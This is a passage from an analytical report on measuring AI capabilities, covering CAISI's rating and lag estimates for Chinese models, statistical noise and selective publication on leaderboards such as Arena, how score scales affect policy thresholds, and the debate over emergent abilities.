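| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% | 70 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 79% | 74% | 48 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | Unbounded |

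A 3-percentage-point lead on SMT 2025 implies almost as large an Elo gap as a 33-percentage-point lead on ARC-AGI-2, because the SMT scores, 96% and 99%, are so close to 100%. Rounding also matters in that range. CAISI later reported the SMT scores to one decimal place, as 98.7% and 95.7%, which cuts the implied gap from 246 Elo points to 213. An extra decimal place changes the FrontierScience gap by only about 5 Elo points. On OTIS-AIME-2025, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly, so its score puts no upper limit on the gap.

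None of the finite gaps comes close to 460, partly because a benchmark score is an average over tasks of mixed difficulty. Suppose a weaker model solves half the tasks on a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve the first half 99% of the time and the second half 43% of the time. The averages are 47.5% and 71%, which imply a gap of only 172 points, although the gap on each task is 460. Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty always shrinks the gap in this way if the advantage in odds is the same on every task. CAISI's method avoids this by fitting the tasks one by one.

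Mixed difficulty probably doesn't explain everything. The implied gaps range from zero to nearly 300 points, and V4 may simply be closer to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science than in hacking. A single ability number has to fall somewhere between its levels in these areas. The method also comes from school testing. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test-takers and far more questions than the tests it was designed for, and that the models' abilities may cluster. CAISI had 35 models. A good fit alone does not show that equal steps on such a scale are equal steps in ability.

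### From points to months

Few officials have an intuitive sense of what 460 rating points means, so CAISI also reports a time lag. It plots each model's rating against its release date and fits separate straight lines through the American and Chinese frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance, or how long ago American models were as capable as the Chinese model is now. CAISI found that V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so it put V4's lag at about eight months.

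A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the American frontier rises by 60 points a month, it covers a gap of 460 points in a little under eight months. At 30 points a month, it would take over fifteen. So if the frontier speeds up enough, the lag can shrink while the capability gap grows.

A lag does have one advantage over a rating gap. Matching V4 to the earlier model nearest to it in rating uses only the order of the ratings, so squaring every score, as in Stevens's test, would not change the answer. It would change the trend lines, because squaring turns a straight line into a curve.

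Estimates of V4's lag differed considerably. CAISI read DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper conceded a longer lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected to CAISI's figure and cited an index from the research group Epoch AI that also uses item response theory. On that index, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

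Brand and Lambert traced CAISI's large rating gap to three benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They objected to these because CAISI ran V4 on only part of the first and estimated the rest, the second is private, and CAISI scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. Their arithmetic fits the table of implied gaps, where these three have the largest finite gaps. The three also count heavily because CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, that rule gives the three disputed ones half of the total weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth.

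CAISI responds that it committed to the suite beforehand and did not choose benchmarks based on results. It also argues for non-public tests, because a developer cannot have trained on them. This is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking, but it does not settle whether abstract puzzles should count for as much as all of mathematics. The 28-point margin accounts for chance in the results, but not for the choice of tests. An official whose threshold concerns cyberattacks would do better to look at the cyber results than at any weighting of all nine benchmarks.

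Brand and Lambert also criticised CAISI for running the coding tasks with a simple command-line setup and a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate tools, such as Claude Code, and the models may do better there. CAISI used one setup to keep the results comparable. The two critics disagree about what a better test would be likely to show, because Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

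CAISI's next full assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), implied a shorter lag. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber skills, which CAISI fitted separately, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. CAISI used the same scale but changed the tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits. Some of the drop in the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests.

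Other measures give some support to the shorter figures. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged four benchmarks that test AI agents on work such as software engineering and web research, and also found that GLM-5.2 had overtaken GPT-5.2 after six months. In cyber skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and by less in 2026, with The Decoder giving the 2026 lag as 4 to 7 months.

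Kimi K3, which had done so well in Arena's coding ranking, did much worse in cyber tests a week later. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, a gap of about 330 rating points by the same conversion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also placed it on CAISI's scale, but with a wider margin of error than the other models, because its rating rested on that one benchmark of 41 tasks. A fuller rating may not appear soon. The Associated Press reported in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre, since renamed, had stopped publishing its research.

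## How much of the order on an AI leaderboard is noise?

Chance determines much of the order among neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard, but little of the order among models ranked far apart. An official can therefore often use the leaderboard to tell whether a model is near the top, but usually can't use it to apply a cut-off at an exact rank. More votes or test questions reduce this noise, but they don't remove bias, which arises, for example, when a developer publishes only the best of many attempts.

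### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text leaderboard by 22 November 2026. A visitor compares two answers and can pick one, call a tie, or mark both as bad. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and fixes the scale by giving an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1114.

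About a quarter of the votes are ties, which pull ratings closer together. When Arena leaves them out, the leader has 1550 points instead of 1526, and its lead over the fourth model is 24 points instead of 19. This difference comes from the choice of method, so collecting more votes would not remove it.

Arena publishes a score with a margin of error for each model, along with a "raw rank" and a "rank spread". The raw rank is the model's place when Arena sorts the scores, with no ties allowed. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error permit:

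- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

Arena was using this format by December 2025. Before that, it calculated ranks from the endpoints of the intervals, so several models could share a rank. The change did not affect the scores or intervals. But a rule about "the top-ranked model", which could have covered several models under the old method, now covers exactly one.

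These are some of the entries from Arena's table of 18 November 2026:

| Raw rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
| 36 | Z.ai | 1475 ± 4 | 51,019 | 24–53 |
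| 40 | SpaceXAI | 1475 ± 5 | 27,653 | 25–55 |
| 100 | DeepSeek | 1439 ± 4 | 51,180 | 87–117 |

Only the top three models could be first, while the model in 24th place could be anywhere from 9th to 50th. Under the hypothetical rule that defined "frontier" as the top 38 models, 24 would qualify wherever their true scores fell within their intervals. Another 29, including the Z.ai and SpaceXAI models, could fall on either side of the cutoff. The DeepSeek model, in 100th place, is far below the cutoff.

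The rank spread is a rough guide to which models are tied. Arena says that two models are tied if their spreads overlap. By that rule the first and fourth models are tied, because both could be third, yet the leader's score interval (1516 to 1536) lies entirely above the fourth model's (1501 to 1513). Requiring that score intervals not overlap is also stricter than necessary, because independent errors partly cancel. The second and third models are 11 points apart, and the margin on that gap is about 8 points (the square root of 5² + 6²), so the gap is probably real, even though the third model's spread includes first place. It is the only one of the 49 gaps between neighbours in the top 50 that is larger than its margin.

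The spreads can also be too narrow. If each interval has a 95% chance of containing its model's true score, about 21 of the 427 intervals will miss it.

### How many votes it takes to separate two models

Suppose two nearly equal models meet n times without ties. The standard error of the win rate, which is its typical chance error, is 0.5/√n. In an even contest one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so:

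standard error of the rating gap ≈ 347 / √n

A measured gap reaches the usual 95% limit when it is 1.96 standard errors wide. If the true gap is exactly that wide, the measured gap will fall below the limit half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) requires a true gap about 2.8 standard errors wide, which takes about twice as many votes for the same gap.

| True gap in points | Stronger model's win rate | Votes to reach the 95% limit | Votes for 80% power |
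|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 947,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the votes needed to tell them apart, so a leaderboard can quickly show that one model is much better than another but may never show which of two close rivals is ahead. The formula fits the published margins of error fairly well. For the leader, with 4,273 votes, it gives 10.4 points, and Arena reports 10.

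Arena counts ties as half wins, which reduces the number of votes needed by about a quarter when a quarter of the votes are ties. But it compares most pairs of models indirectly, through their contests with many other opponents. This raises the number needed, because the errors in both ratings add to the uncertainty in the gap. Without ties, two models would each need about 37,000 votes against the rest of the field for a 5-point gap between them to reach the 95% limit.

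An error in a model's score changes its rank more when many other models have similar scores. Arena's November table had 22 models within 40 points of the top, unevenly spread. Losing 10 points would move the leader down one place and the 24th-ranked model down between 11 and 16 places. If twenty models were spread evenly over 40 points, a 10-point error would move a model about five places.

First place means little when it is based on few votes. In a small Arena table from 21 December 2025, a Baidu model ranked first with only 179 of the table's 52,096 votes. Its score had a margin of error of 47 points either way, and its rank spread ran from 1st to 38th.

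### How often the leader is really the best

Benchmarks with fixed questions are noisy too, because a different set of questions would have given different scores. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. When the researchers redrew the test questions, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time. They also used multiple comparisons with the best, a method that produces a set of all the models the data cannot rule out as the best. To include the best model at least 95% of the time, the set had to contain 8 to 35 models.

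Naming the wrong winner matters less when the contenders are nearly equal. If 35 models are within a point of one another, an official who picks the wrong one still has a good idea of how capable the best models are. But the top score is probably a little too high, because the model in first place is likely to have got there partly through luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much chance inflated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far each winner's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After adjusting for the size of the sets, they estimated that the leading score was 0.9 percentage points too high. Thirteen models belonged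 in the top tier, and each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the redrawn rankings.

An error of 0.9 points is small compared with the difference between a strong model and a weak one, but the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks also reduces the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

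Differences between neighbouring ranks are the hardest to defend. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary significance test. A low number is to be expected, because neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared every pair among five models on each of four tasks. In seven of these comparisons, the models were within two percentage points of each other. In six of the seven, none of four statistical tests found a difference, and the tests disagreed about the other one.

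Sometimes a leaderboard has a clear winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) corrects for picking the winner after seeing the scores. On Chatbot Arena data, the correction still left a single best model, a version of ChatGPT-4o.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a few votes would change the order of a leaderboard. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ratings. On an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

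The second-placed model had lost the two removed contests to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Losing to a much weaker model lowers a rating more than losing to an equal, so removing those two losses was enough to lift the model into first place. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume that the leader will consistently outperform the others in use (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*).

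The researchers chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Their result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. People still treat basketball results as meaningful, though ratings based on them are similarly fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, or 0.015%, changed the top team.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change which model ranked first. They suggest that better questions and judges may explain this. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a near-tie at the top is less likely among six models than among dozens.

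Checking a leaderboard repeatedly adds another source of error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed to err in 5% of runs made at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of them, because each check was another chance to be wrong. An official who checked a leaderboard every week and acted the first time a model seemed clearly in the top ten would have the same problem.

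Khosravi and Huo solve this by imagining gamblers who bet, question by question, that one model will outscore another. If that model is no better, the gamblers' average winnings have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake, however often anyone checks. Large winnings are therefore good evidence that the model is better. The full method combines such bets across every pair of models. It works for models that answer the same questions, but not for head-to-head votes like Arena's.

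### Which differences count as noise

The amount of noise in a ranking depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) showed this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The study used results for 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each worded in 100 ways, which makes 570,000 answers per model. Treating every answer as separate evidence made the models' ranks seem certain.

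Those ranks apply only to that exact set of questions. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects they might have tested, the ranks became much less certain, and any of three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but the error was larger in the second because models that do well in one subject may do worse in another. Changing the wording of the questions mattered much less.

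Within a single subject, it can be impossible to rank the models at all. They were almost indistinguishable in virology but fell into several distinct groups in clinical knowledge. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) found the same contrast between abstract algebra, where the models were indistinguishable, and high school macroeconomics. An official worried about biological weapons would therefore learn little from a precise overall rank on MMLU.

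Neuhof and Benjamini also point out that a difference can be real but too small to matter. With 570,000 answers per model, even tiny gaps are statistically significant. They suggest deciding beforehand how large a gap must be to matter, such as two percentage points of accuracy, and then testing whether the models differ by more than that.

On Arena, voters may also disagree because they want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, cast in 116 languages. Separate rankings for each language or language family matched that group's votes much better than the overall ranking did. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the language-family rankings, and one of them, Grok-4, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include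 Arabic and Hebrew.

Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. By one of its counts, 72% of the decisive votes are offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. But if one model beats another in 64 of 100 contests, its 36 losses offset 36 of its wins, so 72% of the votes are offset even though the stronger model is a solid 100 points ahead. The paper also says that a 50-point lead gives a 53% chance of winning, which makes the top 50 models look almost equal. The Elo formula gives 57%. The lower figure comes from using e as the base in the formula instead of 10.

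The language rankings may be partly noise. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, which is about two contests per model if all 52 models took part. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to build it. They found that language groups separated the models more than random groups did, so some of the effect is probably real. Testing the rankings on votes that weren't used to build them would show how much of the effect is real.

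They also report that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well enough. This test is easy to pass, because any ranking and its exact reverse would together predict the winner of every decisive vote.

### Private testing and selective publication

Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it shrinks as votes accumulate. But if a leaderboard is biased towards particular models, extra votes can make their scores look more precise without correcting the bias.

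*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The one Meta made public took second place, according to the paper's conference version.

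Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each receives 4,000 votes. The standard error of each score is then about 5.5 points. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors too high, so a developer that published only the best one could report a score about 11 points above the truth. On the November table, that would lift a model from 24th place to about 12th. New votes after release could correct this error, but not if the version on the leaderboard differs from the one customers get, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena did not guarantee that the two were the same.

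Private attempts help less on benchmarks with fixed questions, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right and their scores rise and fall together. Yang and Chen calculated that in a range of plausible cases, 27 related versions offer as many chances for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard survived an allowance for 27 private attempts, but another failed after an allowance for three.

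Singh and colleagues also found that Arena gave some developers much more data, which they can use to train their models, than others. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points against the same opponent. The model may have become better at pleasing Arena's voters without becoming much more capable in general.

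The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. It accepts that private testing has legitimate uses, because the public can try models still in development while the models stay anonymous. It recommends that Arena publish every score, limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, show models to voters more evenly, and announce when it removes a model, which by the paper's count it had failed to do for 205 of the 243 models.

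Singh and colleagues asked Arena about uneven treatment in November 2024, and the next month, before their paper came out, Arena published a policy that promised to show models to voters at consistent rates. They believe their questions partly prompted the policy, but they continued to see disparities afterwards. Arena now also publishes a *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), whose October 2026 entries record new models and a change to how it calculates one of its scores. But a list of published models doesn't show how many private versions came before them, and Yang and Chen wrote in September 2026 that this number is not public.

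### What Arena's votes measure

Even a perfectly precise and unbiased Arena score would still measure how often people prefer a model's answers. Huang and colleagues note that common topics in the votes include poetry and film recommendations. Arena users would rarely test whether a model could break into a power company's network.

The models on the board are also not in the order one would expect from a ranking by dangerous capability. On Arena's list of 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6 was one place above Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2. In the table from four days earlier, a Moonshot model under the "Kimi K3 license" was 20th, three places above OpenAI's highest-ranked model. Those two models' scores were only two points apart, so voters liked them about equally. Yet Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write software exploits.

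## Can a change of scale by itself move a model across a threshold?

A change of scale cannot move a model across a threshold if officials convert the threshold in the same way as the scores. The conversion preserves their order, and a yes-or-no rule depends only on which side of the threshold a model is on. This is a serious objection to worrying about percentiles or Elo ratings in AI governance. It holds for the simplest kind of rule, but many decisions about thresholds also depend on distance, so a distorted scale can change them.

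### The proof and its conditions

Let x be a model's score, t the threshold, e the error in a measurement, and g an order-preserving transform that never gives two different scores the same value. Then:

x ≥ t exactly when g(x) ≥ g(t)

x + e ≥ t exactly when g(x + e) ≥ g(t)

The line without e applies to a model's true score, and the line with e applies to the score an evaluator measures. So if measurement error puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold on one scale, it does so on the other scale too.

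Suppose experts' scores on a 100-question test follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A developer must add safeguards once a model scores 90, which is the 97.7th percentile. A model whose true score is 88 is at the 96.4th percentile, below the threshold on both scales. If it scores 91 by chance, it is at the 98.2nd percentile, above the threshold on both. The model's true score is two questions below the threshold on one scale and 1.3 percentile points below it on the other, but the rule depends only on whether the measured score reaches the threshold, not on the distance.

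The transform must not merge different scores, but percentiles from a small comparison group do. On the easy ten-model benchmark described earlier, every score from 61 to 75 is at the 10th percentile, so an official could not express a threshold of 70 questions as a percentile of that group. Rounding causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Decisions that depend on distance

The choice of scale can affect where a panel sets a threshold if it chooses the threshold by distance. Suppose a panel wants safeguards to begin halfway between an average expert and one at the 98th percentile. The halfway point is the 74th percentile if the panel measures distance in percentiles, but about the 85th if it measures in standard deviations. A model at the 80th percentile would need safeguards only under the first threshold. The proof does not rule this out because the panel would be setting two different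 thresholds, not converting one threshold between scales.

Rules triggered by a gain in percentile have a similar weakness. A developer might promise to retest a model after every improvement of 10 percentile points. Starting from the 50th percentile, that takes a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, but from the 89th it takes 1.10. Above the 90th percentile, fewer than 10 points remain, so the developer would never have to retest, just as the model was catching up with the best experts. Safety margins vary too. A margin of five percentile points equals 0.77 standard deviations below a threshold at the 99th percentile but only 0.13 below one at the 60th.

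When a model takes several tests, a decision can also depend on whether the evaluator converts the scores to percentiles before or after averaging them. The model in the earlier example, at the 50th percentile on one test and the 99.9th on another, averages 75 in percentiles. If the evaluator averages in standard deviations and then converts the result, the model is at the 94th percentile. A rule that covered models averaging at least the 78th percentile would apply to this model only under the second method.

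The proof also holds only if g stays fixed. If officials set the threshold as a percentile and more people or models later join the comparison group, a model can cross the threshold without changing.

### Forecasting when a model will cross a line

Developers need time to prepare safeguards, so they may want to forecast when a model will cross a threshold. In an invented example, two series of models, Fir and Hazel, both improve by 0.25 standard deviations a quarter against a fixed group of experts whose scores follow a bell curve. Fir starts at the 50th percentile and its threshold is the 99th, while Hazel starts at the 16th and its threshold is the 90th. A forecaster takes the first quarter's gain, about 10 percentile points for Fir and 7 for Hazel, and assumes it will repeat every quarter.

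| Quarter | Fir's percentile | Forecast for Fir | Hazel's percentile | Forecast for Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 77 | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| 5 | 89 | 99 | 60 | 50 |
| 7 | 96 | Over 100 | 77 | 63 |
| 9 | 98.8 | Over 100 | 89 | 77 |
| 11 | 99.7 | Over 100 | 96 | 91 |

The forecaster expects Fir to cross the threshold after about 5 quarters, but Fir takes about 9 because its percentile rises more slowly as it leaves the crowded middle of the group. The forecaster expects Hazel to cross after about 11 quarters, but Hazel also takes about 9 because its percentile rises faster as it reaches the crowded middle. The error about Hazel is more dangerous, because a developer who trusted the forecast could be without the required safeguards for half a year.

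Updating the forecast doesn't help Fir much. After a year, Fir is at the 84th percentile, having gained 7 points in the latest quarter. Extending a new straight line from there puts the crossing about two quarters away, but it will take five.

A forecaster who worked in standard deviations would get both dates right, but only because these invented models improve steadily on that scale. Real progress may be steadier in log-odds, or may not be steady on any scale. A forecaster can test this by hiding the last few quarters of results, forecasting them from the earlier ones on each scale, and seeing which scale gives the most accurate forecasts.

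### Evidence from school tests

Education researchers ran into these problems long before AI evaluators did. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states reported the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In *The problem with "proficiency"* (2008), Andrew Ho showed that where a state sets this score can alter or even reverse the trend in the gap between two groups of pupils.

Suppose, for example, that two groups of pupils have bell-shaped scores with averages one standard deviation apart, and every pupil improves by half a standard deviation. If the cut score is at the stronger group's original average, the share of proficient pupils rises from 50% to 69% in the stronger group and from 16% to 31% in the weaker one, so the gap widens from 34 percentage points to 38. If the cut score is at the weaker group's original average, the shares rise from 84% to 93% and from 50%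 to 69%, so the gap narrows from 34 points to 24. In both cases, the gap in average scores stays the same. The gap in proficiency changes because one group has more pupils close enough to the cut score to cross it.

A gap in average scores depends on the scale, even though it involves no cut score. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, rescaled American children's reading scores from two national surveys without changing any child's rank. In one survey, plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white children in the first years of school, and in the other they greatly reduced that growth.

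The choice of scale can also determine whether the gap between two AI developers appears to shrink or grow. Suppose the leader's score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 96% while a rival's rises from 50% to 92%. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4, but on the Elo scale it has grown from 70 points to 128. A government that planned to tighten its rules when the rival was "catching up" would have to decide which scale to use.

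In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang tried to settle the choice of scale by replacing each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. The rescaled gap still appeared to grow rapidly in the early years, but after they corrected for measurement error, it was large and roughly constant. Both the scale and the error had therefore affected the apparent trend. To use this method, an AI evaluator would need a comparable outcome outside the test, such as how often models with a given score complete realistic cyberattacks.

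### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

The best-known argument of this kind in AI began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

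Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, improving p from 50% to 70% raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 17%, and improving it from 70% to 90% raises the share to 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls by one each time. Raising p to the fifth power preserves the order of the models, so it cannot change which models pass a fixed test, but it makes the improvement look much more sudden.

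The three researchers tested this on GPT-3 models. Performance on multiplication and four-digit addition jumped when they counted only perfect answers, and rose smoothly when they gave partial credit. When they added more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance, because with too few questions a low success rate had been indistinguishable from zero. In BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They took image-processing networks whose errors shrank gradually with size, counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, and got a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images.

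The paper states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went further in its publicity, reporting that the finding could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". The experiments don't support that conclusion. They show that a jump on an all-or-nothing metric is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Such a jump can still matter to people affected by the model.

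### Jumps that matter for policy

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and doesn't help. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about the partial-credit metric used in the GPT-3 experiments. If a model answers 2724 when the right answer is 9724, the metric counts one wrong digit, though the answer is off by 7,000.

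Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a long series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest.

Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of its attacks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. The additional successful attacks do real harm, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly. A threshold at half of all attacks completed covers exactly the same models as a threshold at 96.6% of steps right, so the choice of metric doesn't change the rule.

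It does make a difference to how much warning people get. A model that completes 1% of attacks may seem harmless, but in this example it already gets 79% of the steps right. An evaluator who tracked the steps would see the danger coming earlier. (Real attacks are messier, because steps differ in difficulty and a capable model may notice a mistake and try again.)

This works only if the smooth metric can predict the one that matters, and Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly objected that the "mirage" paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would show a jump, or when.

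A follow-up study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), found one reason why prediction is hard. It examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers began with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. On one science benchmark, this was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. Converting the logarithm to an ordinary probability did not change the rank correlations, because the conversion preserves order. But when the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong options, only about 40% of the questions still had such a strong correlation.

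That comparison brings in new information, so it is not a change of scale. A model might give the right answer a probability of 3% and one of the wrong options 4%, and get the question wrong. Another model might give the right answer only 2% but every wrong option 1% or less, and get it right. The second model passes despite its lower score on the smooth metric, so the invariance proof doesn't apply. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous score that also accounts for the wrong options, did not restore the correlation. A smooth metric is therefore not enough for a good forecast if it leaves out part of what decides success.

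### Where the debate stood in 2025 and 2026

Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. Performance on certain tasks began to rise only once the loss fell below a particular level, and the same turning point appeared with continuous metrics. Loss may still be an unreliable early warning of such jumps. Berti and colleagues cite a later experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

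*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reported abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is good evidence that the changes in those models were not purely an artefact of scoring, though a change in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous capability.

In a 2025 analysis reported by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The analysis covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. However, pooling thousands of models from different developers could hide jumps that occur at a different size in each model family, so one developer's next model could still improve abruptly.

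A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, also described in the survey, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size could see a sudden jump. The researchers found similar clusters of high and low scores in language models, even with a continuous metric. If this also holds for the largest models, which developers can rarely afford to train more than once, a forecast should give the probability that the next model will cross a threshold rather than a date for the crossing.

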